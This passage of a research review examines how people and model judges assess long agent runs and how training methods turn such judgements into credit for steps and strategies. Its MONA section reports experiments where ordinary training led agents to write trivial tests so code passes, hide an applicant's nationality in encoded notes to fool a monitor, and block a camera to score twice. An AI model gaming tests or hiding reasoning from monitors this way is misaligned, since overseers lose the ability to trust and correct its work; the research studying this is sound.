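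*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on judging which of two plans is better. Three experts compared 40 pairs of evaluation packages, each containing a plan for testing an agent and the code to carry it out. Their agreement across five criteria was 0.923 on a version of kappa for more than two people. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of the 40 cases. Matching their choice was fairly easy, because the experts preferred the same system in 79.5% of comparisons. The model matched the experts on the quality of the plan in only half the cases.

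Zhou and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the subjectivity of judging plans. Subjectivity probably isn't the whole explanation, because it should also have made the experts disagree with each other, and their overall agreement suggests that they mostly didn't. The experts compared written plans for testing an agent, which is easier than working out a strategy from a long record of actions.

None of these studies asked annotators directly whether the agent should have taken a different approach. In Oota and colleagues' study, people agreed only weakly even on the simpler question of whether an agent had kept to its written plan. High agreement would not show that annotators were right, because they could share a gap in knowledge. A better test would be to ask annotators for the best alternative at a particular step, then continue the run from there with their suggestion and see whether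 it works.

### Runs that complete the wrong task

*AgentHorizon* tests model judges with pairs of tasks that differ in one important requirement. Annotators wrote two similar instructions, carried out both on a computer and recorded every step. Each recording should count as a success for its own instruction and a failure for the other. In one 115-step example, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangular accent, but the annotator drew a pentagon, then did all the colouring and exporting correctly.

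Even careful people found it hard to confirm that a long run had succeeded. Annotators made 850 recordings of tasks they had designed, but the researchers removed 327 from the successes because reviewers' concerns remained unresolved. This left 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps.

A person competently completed some task in every recording, so a judge can't rely on crashes or unfinished work to recognise a failure. When Qwen 3.6 27B judged recordings without seeing the instructions, it accepted 98.9% of the successes and 98.9% of the failures. In these recordings, a judge therefore can't tell whether the person did the task in the instructions from how competent and complete the work looks.

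The judges also made different kinds of mistakes. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.5 had the best average accuracy when it worked as an agent with tools. It rejected 90.0% of the failures but accepted only 71.8% of the successes. Qwen 3.6 27B, reading the whole record directly, accepted 93.8% of the successes but rejected only 61.5% of the failures. Their averages are about three points apart, but in training GPT-5.5 would discard many successful runs, while Qwen would reward many failed ones.

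Unwanted side effects, such as posting a project update to a channel for the entire staff, were the hardest failures to identify. GPT-5.5 both rejected the run and named the right type of failure in 24.1% of these cases, compared with 77.7% of cases where the agent had missed the main goal.

*AgentHorizon* doesn't test for loops or gradual drift, and its failures come from swapped instructions rather than poor strategies. A similar design could still test how well judges assess strategy. Two copies of a project could fail the same date test, one because of a fault in the export module and the other because of a fault in the library version. A judge would see the same first eight steps for both and could inspect each project. The judge should accept the plan to edit the export module in the first copy and reject it in the second. Because the steps would be identical, the judge could only succeed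 by checking what the agent had failed to check.

### Why careful readers go wrong

Reviewing one long recording for *AgentHorizon* took about three hours, on top of the four hours needed to create it. Annotators probably become less careful over that much work, but a low kappa could mean either that they were tired or that the case was ambiguous. Having them judge a few of the same steps again later would help distinguish these causes.

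Judges may also lack the necessary knowledge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave coding tasks to annotators with technical training, which helps them follow what an agent does. But recognising a better plan can require much narrower knowledge, such as which version of a date library drops time zones.

Knowing the result can influence how annotators judge earlier decisions, as it did for Baron and Hershey's students. Li and colleagues' annotators saw the complete run and its automatic test result, and were instructed to treat a failing result as evidence of a fault unless the record clearly showed otherwise. This makes sense for explaining failures, but it can lead annotators to fault sound decisions that turned out badly by chance. To judge a decision fairly, a reader should first see the run only up to the point where the decision was made.

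A model's draft labels can also influence annotators. The two researchers in the study by Li and colleagues did not see the model's labels. Their kappa on whether a run contained any of the five faults was 0.751 with each other and about 0.63 with the model. If they had started by correcting the model's labels, both figures would probably have been higher, even if their final labels were no more accurate. Agreement figures from studies with and without drafts are therefore not comparable.

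Models can have similar difficulty judging the run itself. Hu and colleagues had agents take over failed runs at or after the decisive mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. They tested six agents at six takeover points. Even in the best combination of agent and takeover point, the agent recognised a problem in the earlier work only 44.0% of the time.

### What people mean by their feedback

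When someone calls a step good, they may mean it was better than usual for this agent, it was the best available move, or it brought an immediate gain. Researchers studied these differences in simpler learners before language agents were common.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that people's feedback depends on how the learner currently behaves. Participants training a simulated dog were more likely to praise the same imperfect behaviour if the dog had done worse before. The paper's training method, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of how much better or worse an action is than what the learner would usually do.

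If people judge language agents in the same way, old labels become misleading as the agent improves. An annotator who has watched an agent edit the export module 30 times may praise it for finally opening the exported file. Once agents open the file routinely, the annotator may give no praise for that step, or may complain that it came too late. A trainer who combines labels from several versions of an agent would be mixing different standards.

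Comparisons are also open to interpretation. Training methods often assume that people prefer the stretch of behaviour, or *segment*, that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people prefer the segment with less regret. If chance plays no part, the regret of a segment that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$ is

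$$V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

This is the best result available at the start, minus the reward collected and the best result still available afterwards.

Take the version of the date test with five failing tests, and suppose the agent has three steps left. Each test that starts to pass earns 1 point. Installing version 3 of the library would fix all five, while removing the time zones would fix three and leave no time to fix the others. Two agents each take two steps:

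| Segment | Reward collected | Best further reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: removes the time zones, then reruns the tests | 3 | 0 | 5 − (3 + 0) = 2 |
| B: finds the wrong version, then installs version 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 − (0 + 5) = 0 |

Someone who judges by the reward collected prefers A, and someone who judges by regret prefers B. In a common model of noisy choices, the chance of choosing A is

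$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is A's lead over B on whichever measure the person uses. With a lead of 3 in reward, the chance is 95%. With 2 more points of regret, $d$ is −2 and the chance is 12%. A trainer who assumes the wrong measure would therefore draw the wrong lesson from most of this person's choices.

In Knox and colleagues' experiment with a simulated delivery task, regret predicted people's choices better than collected reward did. Their later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what a trainer learns by assuming that choices reflect reward when they actually reflect regret. The trainer learns something close to the advantage of each action under the best policy, not its reward.

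People's standards can also be changed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this in studies of reinforcement learning from human feedback: showing people the quantities behind a given standard, training them to follow it, and changing the wording of the question. All three brought people's choices closer to the intended standard.

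Much of this evidence comes from small simulated worlds, where the best move is fairly easy to see. In a long coding run, a reader who doesn't think of the library version may prefer segment A even when trying to judge by regret, because the only difference they can see is three passing tests. To judge strategy, it is better to ask "Which agent is now in a better position to finish the task?" than "Which is better?", but the reader still needs to know enough to answer.

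### Choosing help for the judge

Several aids can reduce the work or improve the judgement, each with its own costs:

- *Summaries* save reading time but can leave out the detail that matters. In one test in *AgentHorizon*, a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot did no better than chance. A few clear excerpts may be better than a poor view of everything. At roughly the same cost, Wang, Gu and colleagues' judge was 91.2% accurate with 16 larger screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 tiny ones. Each claim in a summary should link to the original step.
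- *Timelines* make the course of a run easier to see. Gao and colleagues' tool labels each turn and groups the turns into phases. For one failed coding run, it showed two dead ends, a repair, and then a submission even though the agent had noted that it couldn't test the repair. That last pattern appeared in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, too few to make it a reliable warning sign. Developing the labels took the two main annotators more than 30 hours in total.
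- *Paired runs* give the judge an alternative to compare, but someone has to read the second run and pay for it, which on OSWorld-Pro can mean almost $10. A person should check close comparisons, since no model judge averaged more than 70% on Plan-RewardBench.
- *Experts* can suggest plans that neither the agent nor an ordinary annotator would consider. Having one label every step can take 5 to 20 hours, so it makes sense to save experts for the few decisions that seem to matter most.
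- *Model drafts* are the cheapest aid. The best judge in OSWorld-Pro cost about $0.82 per run, and GPT-5.5 cost about $0.40 per run in *AgentHorizon*. Readers should write down their own verdict before opening the draft, and pay particular attention where the model says that an approach can still work.

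## Turning judgements of strategy into training

A judge's verdict changes an agent only when a training method turns it into numbers that make some actions more likely and others less. The same verdict can teach the agent different things about planning, depending on whether the method attaches those numbers to the plan, to single steps or to the whole run.

### What outcome training reinforces

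Researchers usually compare new methods with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each run gets a reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StraTA*, write the advantage of run $i$ in a group of $G$ runs as

$$A^i = \frac{r^i - \text{mean}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}{\text{std}(r^1,\dots,r^G)}$$

Training then makes every action in a run with a positive advantage more likely, and every action in a run with a negative advantage less likely. Here are four invented runs of the failing date test:

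| Run | What happens | Steps | Reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lists the packages and installs version 3 | 5 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Edits the export module until an automatic update happens to install version 3 | 40 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Edits the export module to the end | 40 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Lists the packages and finds the wrong version, but the package server is down | 8 | 0 | −1 |

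Run B was lucky and wasteful, yet each of its needless edits gets the same advantage as the repair in run A. The check in run D was sound but gets an advantage of −1. The long run's overall influence depends on the implementation. Xue and colleagues average over the steps of each run, so A and B have equal influence. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives equal weight to every word the model writes, so B would have about eight times the influence of A if the steps were equally long.

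More runs solve part of this problem. Lucky updates are rare, so over many groups the runs that check the version will succeed more often, and training will make the check more likely. But a pass/fail reward never corrects waste that doesn't endanger success.

If every run in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing about the task. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled runs from an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters on several long tasks. 96.5% of the runs failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. Yet 72.2% of the actions in the failed runs showed something useful, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

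### Rewarding a strategy across several runs

StraTA separates the choice of plan from its execution by having the agent write a strategy first:

1. The model reads the task and writes 32 short strategies. Because many are near-copies, the method keeps four that differ strongly in meaning.
2. The agent carries out each strategy in eight runs, with the strategy in its prompt at every step.
3. Each strategy's reward is the average result of the better half of its runs, so that clumsy execution counts less against a good plan.
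4. The method applies the GRPO formula twice, first to compare the four strategies and then to compare the eight runs under each strategy.
5. After each run, the model marks the steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped. Each marked step loses 0.1.

Suppose checking the packages first succeeds in six of its eight runs of the date test, editing the export module succeeds once by luck, and the other two strategies never succeed. The four rewards are 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.68, −0.15, −0.76 and −0.76. Training now makes the plan to edit the export module slightly less likely. StraTA could therefore have corrected the plan in the running example if one of the four strategies had included the version check.

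Other faults would remain. A strategy that works in half of its runs gets as much reward as one that always works, because only the better half of the runs counts towards the reward. The strategy's reward doesn't depend on the number of steps, and the last stage of the method doesn't penalise needless edits that follow the strategy. The agent also keeps its strategy for the whole run, so it can't replace the plan when it finds the time zone in the exported file at step 9. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed strategy can become restrictive.

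StraTA and GRPO each trained a 7-billion-parameter model using 32 runs per task. Compared with GRPO, StraTA raised success from 79.3% to 93.1% on the household tasks of ALFWorld and from 71.5% to 84.2% in the simulated shop WebShop. On a set of simulated science experiments, it raised the score from 41.8 to 63.5.

These tests only measure the quality of the strategies indirectly, through success. The most relevant evidence comes from a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, in which selecting for varied strategies raised success on ALFWorld from 79.0% to 87.9% but made almost no difference on WebShop. A researcher could test the strategies themselves by swapping them between runs and seeing whether the agent's success changes.

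### Assigning credit in hindsight

Another approach waits until the run is over and then asks which steps led to the result. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call their version HCAPO:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, and each run receives its GRPO advantage.
2. The same model rereads each step with the successful end state added to its prompt. The method records how likely the model now is to choose the action it took.
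3. Dividing this likelihood by the average for the run gives a ratio $\rho$. A ratio above 1 means that the action fits the known ending better than the run's other actions do.
4. The method multiplies $\rho$ by the run's reward, standardises the result within the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage.
5. In successful runs, it ignores negative corrections so as not to discourage steps that may have helped.

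In the earlier example of a wasteful run, the agent lists the packages at step 38 and passes the test at step 40. A model shown the ending should assign a high probability to the package check and a low one to another change of notation. The last three steps then get more credit than the edits, though the edits still get some. HCAPO could therefore reduce this kind of waste. In the original failed run, however, the reward is zero, so $\rho$ has no effect and the method can't identify the bad decision.

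Training a 7-billion-parameter model with HCAPO gave success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. The gain over GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different runs, was at most one percentage point. Tan and colleagues also found that runs on WebShop averaged about 5.8 steps after training with HCAPO and 7.8 after GRPO, which is direct evidence that the agent wasted fewer steps.

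Failed runs can also provide credit if the trainer already knows the answer. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train search agents on questions with short answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates how likely it would be to give the correct answer from what the agent has found. If $d_k$ measures the gap that remains after call $k$, the next call earns

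$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap earns a credit of 0.69, and a call that adds nothing earns zero. The total credit depends only on the first and last gaps, so padding a run earns nothing. The full method passes some credit back to earlier calls, because a search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results. As a result, the total no longer depends exactly on the first and last gaps alone.

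In the date test, a trainer who knew that the wrong library version was the cause could measure how likely the model is to name it. Looking inside the exported file at step 9 should raise this likelihood, and another edit should not, so the useful step would earn credit even though the run failed. But TRACE can't reward a version check that the agent never makes, and many coding tasks have no short answer to compare with.

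On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 when trained with GRPO and 35.6 when trained with TRACE. Tao and colleagues trained most versions only once. The score counts correct answers, so it doesn't measure how well the agent planned its searches.

TRCA can assign credit without a successful run or a known answer, unlike methods that take milestones from successful runs. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task, with items for finding relevant evidence, completing parts of the task and making invalid moves. Most of the credit goes to the first step that satisfies an item. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 83.3% with GRPO to 94.5% with TRCA on ALFWorld, and from 75.0% to 83.8% on WebShop. TRCA would help with the date test only if the checklist covered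 library versions.

Self-Credit instead has the agent cite its own most important turns, then compares similar turns across the group. A cited turn gains extra credit if at least two successful runs cite it and no failed run does. It receives a stronger penalty if at least two failed runs cite it and no successful run does. Yin and colleagues warn that an agent could cite every turn if its own citations decided the credit. The comparison reduces this risk, but it can penalise a turn because of bad luck rather than bad judgement. For example, two runs in a group might check the version and then fail because the server is down. If both cite the check and no successful run does, the penalty for checking increases. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

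### Scoring promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, train a separate model to score each action by what it makes possible later. (*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, also from 2025, uses the same name for a different method.) *Promise* is the chance that the agent will eventually succeed after the action. *Progress* is the change in that chance since the previous action. The method works as follows:

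1. The agent attempts many tasks, and the environment reports the final results.
2. The method estimates the promise of each action by combining the final result with the scorer's own predictions for later steps. This avoids restarting the agent many times from every step.
3. The scorer learns to predict both promise and progress, by minimising
$$L = L_{\text{promise}} + \beta\,L_{\text{progress}}$$
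where each term is a squared error and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second.
4. When the agent works on a new task, it proposes several actions at each step and keeps those with the highest scores.

Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that must log in before it can post a comment on a web page. Opening the login page takes it away from the comment box, but a perfect promise score wouldn't fall, because a necessary step doesn't reduce the chance of success. Progress therefore adds no new information, but it gives more weight to differences between neighbouring steps, where small errors can reverse the order of two actions.

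The extra emphasis helped a lot on two of three sets of tasks. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter agent that kept eight partial runs and tried eight actions from each:

| Tasks | Scorer trained on outcomes | Promise only | Promise and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (a text game about making objects) | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

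These figures show how well the scorer guides a search. Xi and colleagues also use it in reinforcement learning, but choosing well among 64 candidates doesn't show that an agent has learned to plan without the scorer. The table again reports task results, from which we can learn little about strategy.

For the date test, the scorer could have favoured the package check at step 3 or step 9 only if such a check had led to success in some training runs and the agent had proposed it as a candidate. If every training run had patched the export module and failed, all the edits would have low promise, but the scorer would have no way to identify the better action. A label of correct, correctable or irrecoverable would have the same limitation.

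A trainer should reward the change in promise, because adding up the promise of every step would reward the 28 needless edits in the date test.

### One score for the completed run

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, score a coding run once, after it has ended. Their method ranks an efficient repair above one with many redundant reads and test runs:

1. A model writes a rubric for each task. It covers which files and functions should matter, what kind of edit to expect, whether the agent should avoid repeated checks and how many steps are reasonable.
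2. A scorer reads the completed run and gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how well it meets the rubric. The scorer has learned from pairs of runs, including pairs in which another model preferred one run's process.
3. A failed run earns $(1-\gamma)s$, and a successful run earns $\gamma + (1-\gamma)s$. Because $\gamma$ is above 0.5, every success earns more than every failure.
4. GRPO uses these rewards in place of 0 and 1.

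With $\gamma = 0.7$ and invented rubric scores, the four runs of the date test look like this:

| Run | Rubric score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: checks the version and repairs the fault | 0.9 | 0.97 | +1.24 |
| B: edits the module and succeeds by luck | 0.2 | 0.76 | +0.68 |
| D: checks the version, but the server is down | 0.8 | 0.24 | −0.68 |
| C: edits the module and fails | 0.1 | 0.03 | −1.24 |

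The ranking is much better than under GRPO, although training still rewards the lucky run and penalises the sound check in run D. When all four runs fail, the rubric alone determines which one the agent learns to imitate. This could correct the agent's mistake in the running example if the rubric mentions installed versions. But a rubric based on the error message might name the export module, and training would then favour the run that followed the wrong plan with the most discipline. This risk is realistic because Han and colleagues created their training tasks by putting faults into a project's functions, which gives an agent little reason to look for a fault in the library.

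They compared the rubric with a pass/fail reward, starting from the same model each time. On 500 software tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 61.1% to 63.5%, and its average token use fell from 30,600 to 27,600 per task. A 4-billion-parameter model improved by 2.7 percentage points and used about 10% fewer tokens. The larger model's gain is only 12 tasks, so chance may account for part of it. Lower token use suggests less waste, but an agent can also save tokens by carrying out the same plan more neatly.

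### Can outcomes alone teach strategy?

All of these methods add parts that can fail, so it matters how much outcome rewards can achieve alone. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, models trained only on outcomes learned to search over many steps without anyone labelling good searches. GRPO, an outcome-only method, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 30.0, about 80% of the improvement TRACE achieved. For a 30-billion-parameter model, another outcome-only method achieved more than 90% of TRACE's improvement.

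Outcome rewards can also reinforce a rare good plan very strongly. An agent that checks the library version in only 2% of its runs still has a 48% chance of doing so at least once in a group of 32. If exactly one of the 32 runs succeeds, it gets an advantage of +5.57 and every other run gets −0.18. Nobody needs to recognise the better plan beforehand. StraTA uses this by deliberately generating varied strategies and selecting among them based on outcomes.

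A trainer can also buy step scores instead of training a model to produce them. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use a commercial decision model called Jev 1.13, which answers yes/no questions with probabilities. Their method, published in November 2026, takes three steps:

1. The decision model reads the task and the record of a run, including whether the run succeeded. For each step, it estimates the probability $p$ that the step made progress.
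2. The method compares this with the average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of all the steps in the group:
$$c = \frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$
3. It multiplies $c$ by a chosen weight and adds it to the GRPO advantage of that step.

This gives steps different credit even when every run fails. A 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. The scoring took less than 2% of the training time and cost under $20 per training run.

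Fan and colleagues also examined the agents' behaviour on ALFWorld. Agents trained with GRPO returned to places they had already visited far more often than they went to new ones, while agents trained with the step credit went to new places more often. In one task, the agent trained with the step credit found a cup, heated it and put it away in nine steps, while the agents trained with GRPO and GiGPO each used up all 50 steps. Such behaviour is better evidence about strategy than a success rate. However, the researchers' question for ALFWorld instructed the decision model to count useful new moves as progress and unjustified returns as no progress, so they had supplied part of the strategy themselves.

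The first version of the credit failed on WebShop. Untrained agents often buy the wrong product, so the decision model gave purchases low scores and searches high ones. Training on those scores made the agent search more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing searches only with searches and purchases only with purchases. The agent now learns what to search for or buy partly from the step scores, but it learns when to stop searching and buy only from the outcome.

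Replacing the decision model with a simple rule also failed. The rule gave credit to every valid step that had some effect and wasn't a repeat. After 60 rounds of training, the agent succeeded on 11.4% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% with the decision model. The agent had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but didn't help it complete the tasks.

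For the date test, the decision model could rate a version check above another edit, even in a group where every run fails. But at least one run would have to include the check, and the decision model would have to detect that the edits weren't making progress.

### How much of the gain comes from the baseline?

Four of these papers trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, on the same two benchmarks. The table shows the success rate for GRPO, followed by that for the new method:

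| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 72.8% → 87.0% | 56.8% → 68.5% |
| Decision model added to GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| StraTA | 75.5% → 90.7% | 62.2% → 82.5% |
| TRCA | 77.9% → 92.0% | 71.4% → 78.4% |

GRPO's result on WebShop varies by 14.6 percentage points between papers, a bigger difference than three of the four reported gains. Plain GRPO did better in Zhang and colleagues' paper than HCAPO did in Tan and colleagues' paper. The papers differ in their settings, and StraTA used more runs per task than GRPO usually does, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Within each paper, though, the new method came out ahead, and the gains on ALFWorld are too consistent to dismiss.

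These results suggest that extra credit for steps or strategies helps small models learn faster in short, simulated tasks, especially when successes are rare. There is little evidence that it teaches better planning in runs of hundreds of steps, or that large models with plenty of varied runs still need it.

Asking a model to judge the trained agent's plans wouldn't be enough to show that its strategy had improved. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that has learned to satisfy one rubric may score well with a judge that uses a similar rubric and still choose the wrong approach. A fairer test would use new tasks where the obvious approach fails and a quick check reveals a better one.

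### Approval that ignores the outcome

Outcome rewards also carry a safety risk, because they can teach an agent strategies that earn a high score in ways nobody wanted. These strategies can be hard to notice when they span many steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking when the agent needs at least two steps together to get the undeserved reward.

Their remedy is *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA instead trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

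$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer looks ahead, but later rewards have no influence on the training of the current step. The overseer must also give approval without seeing what the action actually led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to impress the overseer with the current step.

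They tested MONA in three settings built to tempt the agent:

- *Writing tests and code.* A language model first writes tests for a programming task, then writes a program that has to pass them. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial, which made almost any program pass. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA earned less measured reward and produced much better programs across ten repetitions.
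- *Reviewing loans.* The applicant's nationality affects how the loan performs, and a monitor checks the agent's notes for any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the agent to hide the nationality in its notes in code and use it for the decision. MONA did not.
- *Moving blocks past a camera.* An agent in a grid world should score with one block. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and score twice, and MONA avoided this.

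The first two settings have only two steps, and the language model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how it scales. In further experiments, the agent improved when the approval reflected better foresight, and even noisy approval could work well. When the approval depended on outcomes, reward hacking could return. The decision model that Fan and colleagues used would break MONA's rule, because it is given the run's outcome before it scores the steps.

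With MONA, however, the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. In the date test, an overseer who finds the first edit sensible would approve it, and failed runs would never correct the mistake. An overseer who knows about library versions would approve the package check at step 3, and would keep approving it even though it finds nothing 19 times out of 20. MONA therefore suits cases where the overseer's judgement is better than the reward. When the reward is reliable and the overseer might miss a good plan, outcome training is more suitable.

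One example of such a plan comes from AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go. In a match against a champion, it played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. The performance difference lemma implies that perfect estimates of each action's advantage would avoid this loss, but no overseer has them. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they consider the present risks too limited to justify its drawbacks. They developed it for future agents whose strategies people can't evaluate.

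### Which feedback reaches which plan

Training can only strengthen a plan that some run contains or that someone supplies. The table matches each kind of poor plan to feedback that could correct it, on the evidence and arguments above:

| Poor plan | Feedback that can reach it | What the feedback needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteful: succeeds with needless work | A rubric score that ranks successful runs (SWE-TRACE), or hindsight credit (HCAPO) | A rubric that allows useful checks, or a model that recognises needless steps once it knows the ending |
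| Myopic: takes an early gain that blocks a better result | Rewards for whole strategies (StraTA), or scores for later prospects (AgentPRM) | Some runs that give up the early gain and do better |
| Doomed, but other runs of the task use a better plan | Outcome rewards (GRPO), or rewards for whole strategies (StraTA) | Enough varied runs, and a reliable test of success |
| Doomed in every run | A plan from an expert, then credit for steps towards the known answer (TRACE) or on a checklist (TRCA) | Someone who knows what the agent should have tried |
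| Succeeds by luck | The average result of several runs of the same strategy | Enough runs for the luck to average out |
| Earns reward over several steps in a way nobody wanted | Approval of each step without seeing the outcome (MONA) | An overseer who can judge where each step leads |
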